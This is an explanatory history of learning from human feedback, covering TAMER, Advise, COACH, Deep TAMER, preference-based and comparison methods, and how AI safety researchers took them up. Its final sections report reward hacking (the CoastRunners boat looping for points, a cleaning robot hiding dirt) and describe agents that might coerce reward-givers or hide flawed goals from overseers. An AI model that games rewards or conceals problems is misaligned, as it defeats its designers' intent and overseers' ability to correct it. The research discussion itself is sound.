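TAMER tries to predict the size of the trainer's feedback. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), instead treated feedback as a label that says whether an action was right or wrong. Their group included Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who had worked on Sophie's Kitchen. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that each label has only a probability C of being correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received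 minus the number of "wrong" ones, then:

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is right, two give 94%, and one "right" and one "wrong" give 50%. With C at 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 50%. The full version assumes that each state has only one right action, so a "right" label for one action also lowers the probability of the others. Advise also learns from the task's own reward and chooses an action by multiplying the probabilities from the two sources, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many points of reward a "right" label is worth.

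Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using synthetic feedback to control how often the labels came and how often they were correct. They scored each method on a scale where 0 was the same agent learning without a teacher. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of three methods that turned labels into numerical rewards. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01 on Pac-Man, about the same as the unaided agent, while the other three scored between −0.33 and −2.87. One of the three beat Advise on Pac-Man when half the actions were labeled and 80% of the labels were correct.

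The main comparison gave Advise the true value of C, which nobody knows for a real person, and left out delayed feedback. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* reports that Cederborg and colleagues validated the method with human trainers in 2015.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

Both TAMER and Advise assume that an action deserves the same feedback regardless of how the agent behaved before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two attempts, some people saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden cells, others saw it take a safe but slow detour, and the rest saw it take the best route.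 In the third attempt, everyone saw it take the detour.

After each move, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. The first step of the final detour received an average of 9.8 from people who had seen the dog break the rules, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour twice, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. People praised the step if it improved on what they had seen before and criticized it otherwise.

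MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following that policy from the start. The advantage is positive when the action improves on what the agent usually does, and it falls to zero once the agent has adopted the action, because V rises to meet Q. A trainer who gives less praise as the agent improves, as Cobot's users did, is therefore giving accurate feedback about the advantage. An action that is only fairly good can have a positive advantage early in training and a negative one later.

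Their algorithm is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In the prosthetic arm's actor-critic method, the critic computed δ, the amount by which things went better or worse than expected, and δ is an estimate of the advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy has parameters θ and takes action a with probability π(s, a). Moving θ in the direction ∇π makes the action more likely. Dividing by π compensates for the agent taking more probable actions more often. Positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. With no feedback, f is zero and the policy doesn't change, whereas the arm's movements could become erratic when its trainer was silent.

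According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of TAMER, policy shaping and COACH is recognizing that human feedback is not reward in the ordinary sense. The three methods each treat it as something different. Suppose a robot can either stay where it is or move forward, and earlier praise has led a TAMER agent to predict feedback of 3 for staying and 2 for moving. The robot stays, and the trainer gives a single reward of 1.

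- **TAMER** predicted 3 and received 1, so it lowers its prediction for staying. If the prediction falls below 2, the robot will move forward next time.
- **Advise** counts one more "right" label and becomes more confident that staying is right. A reward of 4 would have had exactly the same effect.
- **COACH** makes staying more likely, because the trainer has indicated that it was better than the robot's usual behaviour. A reward of 4 would have pushed the policy four times as far.

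MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case like this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot trained with TAMER did move forward after its trainer rewarded it for staying still.

They also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, although the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned the three simplest, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a large reward for the whole journey. The robot trained with COACH then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER spread its credit over less than a second and could not reinforce such a long sequence. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the kind of feedback that COACH is designed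 for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform with ordinary users.

*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) points out that COACH scales feedback by the policy's gradient, which weakens the feedback when the policy is nearly fixed and makes an established habit hard to correct. The TurtleBot version adjusted the robot's preferences more directly, which should reduce this problem. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH could settle on poor behaviour even when the trainer's feedback really was the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges whether trainers give advantages, ordinary rewards or judgments of the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH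 to neural networks and tested it in Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw pixels.

### Deep TAMER

TAMER worked only when somebody could describe each state with a short list of well-chosen features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a neural network that took the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input. The game is scored like ten-pin bowling, with a maximum of 270. The player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way down the lane.

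The network's input was two successive screen images of 160 by 160 pixels each, or 51,200 numbers, far too many for it to learn from in a few minutes of feedback. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network beforehand, without a human trainer. They trained this part, an autoencoder that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on screens from random play until it could reduce the two images to 100 numbers. Training with a person then only had to adjust a small network on top of it, which had two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four possible actions.

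The agent also used each piece of feedback many times. It stored all the feedback, about 1,000 pieces per session, and learned from a new sample every ten steps, while trainers gave feedback only about once every 25 steps. Warnell and colleagues widened the range of possible feedback delays to between 0.2 and 4 seconds, because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen. This worked better than the distribution Knox and Stone had suggested, which was concentrated on shorter delays.

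Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Leading deep reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 after training that could take days, probably because the game rarely gives rewards. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screen images, and those agents learned nothing useful.

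Bowling suited the method unusually well. A trainer can judge a throw within seconds, and the result depends on a few decisions, so learning that ignores long-term effects does little harm. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game because data from human trainers was hard to collect.

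## Why did researchers turn from scores to comparisons?

From 2011, researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning asked trainers only which of two actions, or two runs, was better, instead of asking them for numbers. Two groups presented this idea at the same European machine learning conference. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, at the universities of Marburg and Darmstadt, wanted to handle goals that have no natural numerical scale, and described their method in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, at Université Paris-Sud, wanted to train robots whose task nobody could demonstrate or write as a formula, and described their method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*.

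### Why numbers are hard to give

People's scores shift with circumstances, as they did in the virtual dog experiment. Someone comparing two runs may also have shifting standards, but they apply the same standard to both, so the shift matters less. A numerical rating can contain more information than a comparison, but *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) questions whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

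Some outcomes also lack a common scale. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), a longer account of the German group's work, gives the example of chemotherapy, which shrinks a tumour but poisons the patient. In 2009, Zhao and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to choose doses in a simulation. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death, and they noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. An infinite penalty would put avoiding death above everything else, but as Wirth and colleagues point out, it breaks standard algorithms. Because every treatment carries some risk of death, all would have an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm could not rank them.

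People in other fields already make judgments without numbers. A corner in football is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but by no particular amount. Chess commentators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. A learner can tell from these marks that one move is better than another, but not how much either changes the chance of winning.

Akrour and colleagues faced a different problem with swarms of small robots. The desired behaviour is defined for the whole group, so nobody knows what reward each robot should receive. Demonstrations don't help much either, because a person can hardly act as one member of a swarm. But an observer can still see which of two attempts came closer to the goal.

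Comparisons remove only some of the difficulty. A doctor who compares a smaller tumour with milder side effects must still decide which matters more, or that neither outcome is better. But the doctor judges only two particular courses of treatment, and doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh tumour size against side effects for all patients.

### Policies, preference relations and utilities

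In their survey, Wirth and colleagues start from Abbeel and Ng's MDP\R, the Markov decision process without a reward function. They add ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂. This probability need not be exactly 0 or 1, because people make mistakes. They then sort methods by what each one learns from the person's answers.

Some methods search directly for a policy that agrees with the person's answers. Others learn a preference relation, which predicts which of two options the person would prefer, and derive a policy from that. A third group learns a utility function, which gives each option a number so that preferred options score higher. The reward models in RLHF are utility functions.

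With a utility function, researchers can train a policy using ordinary reinforcement learning, and can reuse the function later to train a different kind of policy. However, a utility function puts all outcomes on one scale, so unlike a preference relation, it can't represent the judgment that two outcomes are incomparable.

### Ranking actions by their simulated continuations

The German group's method learns a preference relation over the actions available in each state. It needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and repeats the following steps:

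1. Take a sample of states and consider the pairs of actions available in each.
2. For each action in a pair, simulate what happens if the agent takes that action and then follows its current policy. Do this several times.
3. Compare the simulated continuations. If a statistical test favours one action, record that it is better than the other in this state. Otherwise, record nothing.
4. Train a model to rank the actions in any state, using the recorded preferences. The new policy takes the highest-ranked action.

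For the fourth step, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a separate small model for every pair of actions. With k actions, this takes k(k − 1)/2 models, or 6 for four actions and 136 for seventeen. Each model's output counts as a vote for one of its two actions, and the action with the most votes ranks first.

The method adapts an earlier algorithm by Lagoudakis and Parr, which learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two actions tied for best, the algorithm discarded the state, even when both were clearly better than a third. The new method still learns that both are better than the third. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the two methods on Mountain Car and on the inverted pendulum, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. They also divided the agent's range of movements into finer steps, which made the actions more alike and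 a single best action harder to find. The table gives the share of sampled states from which each method could learn something.

| Task | Number of actions | Earlier algorithm | Preference-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Inverted pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain Car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
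| Mountain Car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the earlier algorithm produced a successful policy less often, while the preference-based method's success rate stayed about the same. Both methods used the task's numerical rewards to decide which continuation was better, so the results show that comparisons can make better use of simulated data even when scores are available.

The chemotherapy simulation tested the case without a common scale. It describes a patient by tumour size and toxicity, and the policy chooses one of four doses each month for six months: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. In the first month, the two quantities change as follows:

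change in tumour size = 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

change in toxicity = 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

Suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. The highest dose shrinks the tumour to 0.98 but raises toxicity to 1.25. The lowest dose cuts toxicity to 0.17 but lets the tumour grow to 2.06. The risk of death rises with both tumour size and toxicity.

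Fürnkranz and colleagues programmed a rule to compare two courses of treatment. A course in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and highest toxicity, and better on at least one of them. All other pairs are incomparable. Since these outcomes have no scores to average, the researchers also needed a new way to compare policies. They required the better policy to be at least as likely, for every possible outcome, to reach that outcome or a preferable one.

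They trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 more. The policy led to a lower death rate than any of the four fixed doses or a dose chosen at random each month, and no random mixture of the fixed doses could beat it on both tumour size and toxicity. They didn't compare it with a policy trained on Zhao's reward function, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment without a numerical penalty for death, but not that the treatment is better than one learned with the penalty of −60.

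No doctor judged these comparisons, and the method needed far too many for a doctor to judge. Four doses make six pairs, and the program compared ten pairs of continuations for each, for a total of 60 comparisons in a single state. The repeated simulation was necessary partly because preferences can't be added together as rewards can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state follows from the next reward and the value of the next state, so the agent can use what it learns about one state to evaluate the state before it. Fürnkranz and colleagues had no equivalent rule for preferences and left finding one to future work. They also hoped to learn from annotated chess games, but those annotations are offline feedback, and their algorithm needed new comparisons for each new policy.

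### Learning a utility from whole runs

The French group learned a utility function. Their 2011 method repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs a new policy while a person watches.
2. The person ranks this run against the earlier ones.
3. A learning algorithm fits a utility function to the rankings.
4. The robot tries variations of its policy without the person, scores them with the utility function, and selects one to show next.

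The fourth step saves most of the person's time. In one experiment, the robot tried 70 policies for each one it showed the person. The utility function thus serves as a reward model, although it was fitted to judgments of complete runs.

To fit the function, Akrour and colleagues needed a way to describe a run in numbers. The policy was a neural network, but its weights made a poor description. A tiny change to a weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, and everything after that will be different. They used the robot's own log of sensor and motor readings instead. Whenever a combination of readings differed enough from all previous ones, the program added it to a list of "sensorimotor states". The description u of a run consists of the fraction of time the robot spent in each state on the list, and its utility is a weighted sum:

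J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The weights come from a standard ranking method, which finds the smallest weights that make each preferred run score at least 1 more than the run it beat:

minimise ½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × (sum of all ξ)

subject to J(preferred run) − J(other run) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0, for every comparison

Here ξ is the amount by which a comparison falls short of the margin, and C sets the penalty for that shortfall. Because some shortfall is allowed, one mistaken answer doesn't make the problem impossible to solve.

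Suppose a robot's list has two states, "turning beside a wall" and "driving through open space". In run A, the robot spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. In run B, it spends 30% and 70%. If the person prefers B, and C is large, the weights become −1 and +1. Run A then scores −0.6 and run B scores 0.4. A new policy that spends 90% of its time in open space scores 0.8, so it is worth trying even though nobody has judged such a run.

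In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze using eight infrared sensors that reached only 6 centimetres, so most places away from the walls looked the same to it. The robot reached the goal after showing an average of 39 policies. When Akrour and colleagues removed the utility function and used only the rankings to guide the search, it needed 140. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the utility function made learning about ten times faster. The function gave no such advantage when they fitted it to the neural network's 121 weights instead of the robot's log. The learned utility also helped only when there was too much behaviour to explore blindly. On a grid of only 16 squares, a search that just looked for new behaviour found the best policy after about 20 runs, compared with about 30 for their method.

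Akrour and colleagues designed the method for robots without an accurate simulator, but they ran these tests in a simulator so that others could reproduce them. They also replaced the person with a program that chose whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

### Choosing the next question

Watching thirty-nine runs is a lot of work, and the person also had to rank each new run against all the earlier ones. Active query selection is meant to reduce this work by choosing the questions whose answers will help the most. Comparing two nearly identical runs provides little information, and the person may get the answer wrong. Comparing an excellent run with a terrible one is easy, but it also provides little information if the answer is already obvious.

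Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, built such a calculation into their method. The person now compared each new run only with the best one so far. Many different sets of weights usually fit the answers a person has given, and APRIL takes this uncertainty into account. If u* describes the best run so far, the value of showing a new run u is:

EUS(u) = average of max(J(u), J(u*)) over all sets of weights that fit the answers

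EUS, the expected utility of selection, uses the larger of the two utilities because the person will choose the run they like better. Suppose two sets of weights fit the answers equally well, and both give the best run so far a score of 5. Candidate A scores 6 with either set, while candidate B scores 10 with one set and 0 with the other. Asking about B is better, even though its average score is 5 and A's is 6. If the robot shows B, the person will end up with a run worth 10 or keep the one worth 5, an average of 7.5. If it shows A, they will end up with a run worth 6 in both cases.

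Averaging over every possible set of weights would take too long, so APRIL fits the utility function twice for each candidate, once as if the person preferred the new run and once as if they preferred the old one. It then weights the two results by a rough estimate of how likely each answer is. On artificial problems, this shortcut worked well with 10 weights and gradually less well as the number rose to 100.

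The researchers tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a twelve-month version of the chemotherapy simulation. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration of the task. Inverse reinforcement learning solved the chemotherapy problem in its second round and Mountain Car after about seven rounds. APRIL caught up in both tasks after about 15 comparisons, each of which gave it one bit of information. A program again did the judging, without mistakes.

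Real people do make mistakes. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of human error. Let z be the difference in true utility between two runs, and δ the person's margin of error. If one run is better by more than δ, the person always chooses it. For smaller differences:

P(first run preferred) = (δ + z) / 2δ

If δ is 1 and the first run is better by 0.5, the person chooses it 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, always leaves some chance of error, however large the difference. Since nobody knows a person's δ, and it may change during training, the method treats every value from 0 to some maximum M as equally likely. Choosing a low M means assuming that the person is reliable.

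In a simulated grid of 25 squares, the researchers separately varied the judge's true reliability and the reliability that the method assumed. When the method assumed a less reliable judge, it learned more slowly, so it kept presenting poor runs that were hard to tell apart. The judge then made more mistakes, even though its true reliability had not changed.

The method needed about 30 comparisons in the grid, 15 to balance a simulated bicycle, and 2 to balance a pole on a cart. It also trained Nao, a humanoid robot, in movements such as raising a hand. This took 10 comparisons when the robot had 13 possible states and 24 comparisons when it had 20 states. Akrour and colleagues do not say whether a person or a program judged the Nao's attempts.

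Two comparisons were enough for the pole only because the researchers had a great deal of other information. They had first recorded 33,000 random movements to learn how the cart and pole behaved. They described each run with nine features, one of which measured how much time the pole spent near its balanced position. The judge's answers only had to show that this feature was the important one.

### Comparing short segments

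Judging complete runs takes time, and a person who dislikes a run may dislike only one part of it. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for comparisons of short segments instead. Both segments in a pair started from the same state, so differences between them came from the agent's actions. Most segments lasted 10 or 20 steps. Those in the bicycle task lasted 300, which was only a few seconds of riding.

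Their method learns a policy directly. It assumes that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers the segment that looks more like what this policy would do. Let θ stand for the parameters of a possible target policy, and d₁ and d₂ for the average distance of each segment from what that policy would do from the same starting state. The distance adds up the differences in states and actions at every step. Then:

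P(first segment preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, and σ sets how noisy the person's answers are. If σ is 1 and the first segment is closer to the target by 1, the person chooses it 84% of the time.

Before any questions, the method treats policies with small parameters as more likely than those with large ones. After each answer, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

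P(θ given the answers) ∝ P(θ) × P(first answer given θ) × P(second answer given θ) × …

No simple formula gives the result, so the method uses a standard simulation technique to draw a large sample of policies from this distribution. It then selects the most probable policy in the sample.

Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. The first, query by disagreement, draws two policies from the current distribution over policies, runs both from the same state, and presents the two resulting segments if they differ enough. The second, expected belief change, generates many pairs of segments. For each pair, it calculates how far each answer would shift the distribution, weights each shift by the probability of that answer, and adds the results. It then presents the pair with the largest total. The second method took about ten times as much computation as the first.

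Choosing questions carefully helped more on some tasks than others. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Random policies often behave almost identically there, so the judge saw little difference within most random pairs. Careful selection also helped a great deal in balancing a pole on a cart. It helped much less with the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing up into a handstand, because 25 random questions were enough. It made little difference on the bicycle, where the researchers started every segment close to balance and a bad policy soon became obvious. Akrour and colleagues reported that Wilson's method needed about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle, while theirs needed 2 and 15, but the two groups used different policies and measures of success.

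The judge in all four tasks was a program that compared each segment with a good policy designed by the researchers. It produced its answers using the formula that the learning method assumed. The experiments therefore measured how quickly the method learns when its assumptions are exactly right. A person may have no complete policy in mind, and may prefer a segment that reaches a good result by an unexpected route, which the formula would count as far from the target policy.

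### Robots and human judges

People were more involved in the research on robot arms. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught a two-armed industrial robot, Baxter, to move groceries across a checkout. A robot can move a knife or a vase across in many ways without hitting anything, but people dislike some of them. They want the robot to keep knives away from people, hold a glass of water upright, and avoid carrying heavy things over fragile ones. Few users could demonstrate an ideal movement, because they would have to specify the position of every joint throughout.

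The robot first proposed a movement, which the user could then improve. On a screen, the user could look through the robot's other options in order and click on the first one that was better. The user could also take hold of the arm, which moved freely in this mode, and push it into a better position at one point along its path. Either response amounts to a comparison, because it shows that the user prefers the new movement to the proposed one. Akrour and colleagues say this form of teaching demands less expertise than demonstration but more than comparison.

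The robot scored each movement with a weighted sum of features φ, and updated its weights w after every correction:

w ← w + φ(improved movement) − φ(proposed movement)

If a user makes a knife pass farther from a vase, the weights linking sharp and fragile objects change, so the robot also tends to keep other sharp objects farther from fragile ones.

Jain and colleagues measured the robot's performance by its regret, the average difference between the user's true scores for the best available movement and the one the robot chose. They proved that if each correction closes some fraction of this gap on average, the bound on regret shrinks at the same rate as it would with perfect demonstrations. In tests on 16 checkout tasks, including some where users taught the real robot, it quickly learned good movements and applied what it had learned to new tasks. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation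 Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the work, added a second robot, PR2, and a third way to give feedback. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, also moved from simulation to a physical robot, the small wheeled e-puck, with a human expert involved in the training.

Some researchers kept using scores. In 2014 and 2015, Daniel and colleagues used numerical ratings to train a robot to grasp objects, with active query selection to decide which attempts a person should rate. Wirth and colleagues note that ratings can always be turned into comparisons by checking which is higher, but the original ratings can't be recovered from comparisons. In 2015, Kupcsik and colleagues combined the two kinds of feedback and found that the mixture worked better, although Wirth and colleagues wanted more experiments with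 people before drawing conclusions about how to combine them.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues applied comparisons to driving, where Abbeel and Ng had been unable to state their own weights. People watched two short simulated drives and chose the one they preferred. From these choices, the method learned how much weight people gave to features such as speed and distance from other cars. It selected each pair so that the person's choice would rule out as many of the remaining sets of weights as possible.

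### Hand-made features and simulated judges

Most of these methods required someone to decide beforehand which features of behaviour might matter. Jain and colleagues supplied 75 features of the arm's movement and its surroundings, and others for pairs of object properties such as "heavy" and "fragile". They also told the robot which objects had which properties. A user could teach the robot how much these features mattered, but not a preference that the features didn't capture. The French group avoided hand-made features by using a list of sensorimotor states, but such a list grows exponentially as the distinctions between readings become finer. The group kept the list below 1,000 states for a robot with eight sensors and two motors.

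The tasks were also small. Two numbers describe the state of Mountain Car and four describe the bicycle. With so few numbers, a weighted sum of features could represent a person's preferences fairly well, and a dozen or so answers could determine the weights. Neither was likely to be true when an agent's only input was images from a screen. Deep TAMER's input from the game of Bowling, for example, contained 51,200 numbers.

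Researchers turned to comparisons because they believed that people compare more reliably than they score, and because some outcomes can't be put on one scale. But most of these tests used programs in place of people, and the programs usually calculated a score for each run and reported which was higher. The tests could show how many answers a method needed, but not whether people would find the questions easy or answer them consistently. In APRIL's chemotherapy test, the simulated judge added tumour size to toxicity and preferred the lower total, which put the two outcomes on the kind of common scale that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

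## Why did AI safety researchers take up the method?

The researchers who developed TAMER and the preference-based methods mostly wanted machines that were easier to teach. Between 2014 and 2017, AI safety researchers took an interest in human feedback because they worried about what a very capable machine would do with a slightly wrong goal. A bad reward function for Tetris does little harm, but a machine cleverer than its designers might stop them from correcting its goal. If people could judge the machine's behaviour as it learned, they wouldn't have to specify the right goal beforehand.

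Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper, was then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes him in a profile as working on how to measure whether machines do what people want, even after they surpass human intelligence.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed a kind of agent that has no goal of its own. He explains it in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, using a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur chooses each action in two steps:

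1. Estimate the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length.
2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

A TAMER agent follows nearly the same rule. Knox and Stone chose it to make learning easier, while Christiano chose it to keep the agent from pursuing outcomes that its overseer hasn't considered. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, whereas a goal-directed program plays whatever move is most likely to win.

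This means Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's judgment, so it isn't obvious why Hugh would want Arthur's help. Christiano answered that the ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers, but Hugh doesn't have to do that thinking himself. Hugh could also rate small internal steps, such as which chess positions to examine next, and a system that made billions of well-judged small steps could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could then help Hugh oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano hoped to improve the overseer and the agent together in this way, because defining an overseer wise enough to judge the whole future of the universe seemed impractical.

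He wanted to avoid two kinds of failure. One was lock-in, in which an agent never corrects a mistake in its goal and the mistake is very hard for people to correct. When Arthur meets an unforeseen situation, he does what Hugh would approve of, so nobody has to decide in advance what he should do, and Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design. The other was concealment, since an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might fix it. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work, and Hugh will probably notice.

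One objection Christiano considered was that Arthur might need internal goals to predict Hugh well. For example, Arthur might run a calculation because it improves the prediction. Christiano replied that Hugh's approval could govern those internal decisions too, but he considered this probably the most important question for further research. He also accepted that there is much more data about cause and effect than about what people approve of, but expected ordinary machine learning techniques to help.

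The ratings could cause accidents. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by penalising needless caution only slightly. If he gave 0.995 for waiting beside a safe bridge, the expected rating for waiting would be just over 0.995, and Arthur would wait.

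Christiano was least comfortable with the version in which Arthur learns about approval only from examples of Hugh's ratings. One worry was that somebody else might enter false ratings, and he wouldn't have used this version where the stakes were high. He also doubted at first that anyone could produce an approval-directed agent by searching through possible agents and testing only their outward behaviour, but he later came to think that ordinary neural network training could probably do it.

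About a year after the original proposal, Christiano restated it in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. The agent would choose the action a with the highest V(a), a measure of how good the operator would judge that action "upon reflection". Christiano noted that a formal version would still have to define "upon reflection" and the operator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety writer, doubted that agents of this general type would tolerate errors as well as Christiano expected. Christiano summarised the objection in an Arbital comment as a concern about how a system trained to predict people would generalise.

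In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano recommended that researchers start from the more practical assumption that they can train a system to do well at tasks on which people can give feedback, and avoid strong assumptions about how the system works inside. The 2017 project fits this advice, but its agents were not approval-directed in the original sense. They maximised total predicted approval over time, so they could accept a step that looked bad in return for better-looking ones later. Their judges also looked at each pair of clips for only a few seconds, so their judgments were far from approval upon reflection.

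### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Many machine learning researchers had little patience for discussions of long-term AI issues in 2016. In a conversation with Dario Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum (*Transcript*, 2016), Conn recalls watching four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing researchers insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. Amodei, then at Google Brain, was a physicist by training who had helped lead a speech recognition project at Baidu, according to the introduction to Wiblin's interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*.

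That June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described AI safety in ordinary engineering terms. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at Stanford, while Christiano was at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended, caused by a wrong objective or by mistakes in how a system learns. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion too speculative. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, two of which bear directly on human feedback.

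One reason was reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designer intended. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and a robot rewarded for cleaning might make new messes to clean. If a designer noticed that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and rewarded it for using bleach, it might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have common causes, so designing each reward function more carefully would not be enough.

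Safety researchers also warned that an agent could exploit a learned reward function, just as it could a hand-written one. If a person supplies the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to coerce that person. Learning the reward function before training the agent and then keeping it unchanged would stop the agent from influencing it, but people could no longer correct it during training.

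The other problem was scalable oversight, or supervising a system when thorough human judgment takes too long to use often. The office robot's real objective might be how happy its user would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the office for every training example, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may learn to hide dirt under the rug instead of removing it.

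Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of attempts but has to perform well in all of them. They drew heavily on an informal essay that one of them had written. They suggested training a model to predict the missing rewards, and cited an earlier study that had done so with direct human feedback. They also suggested letting the agent request the rewards that would teach it most, much as APRIL selected its questions.

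"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested starting with an easy task, such as balancing a pole, and showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts. The next step would be Atari games such as *Space Invaders*, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen frames in which enemy ships blow up. If this took little enough data, a person could supply the rewards for a more complicated task, such as robot locomotion. A year later, Amodei, Christiano and others tested human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots. The 2016 proposal concerned rewards, however, and the use of comparisons came from preference-based research by Akrour, Wilson and others.

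### The CoastRunners boat

By the end of 2016, Amodei had moved to OpenAI, where he and Jack Clark published a real case of reward hacking. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing, and had included the game in an internal test of how well agents learned to race.

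The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

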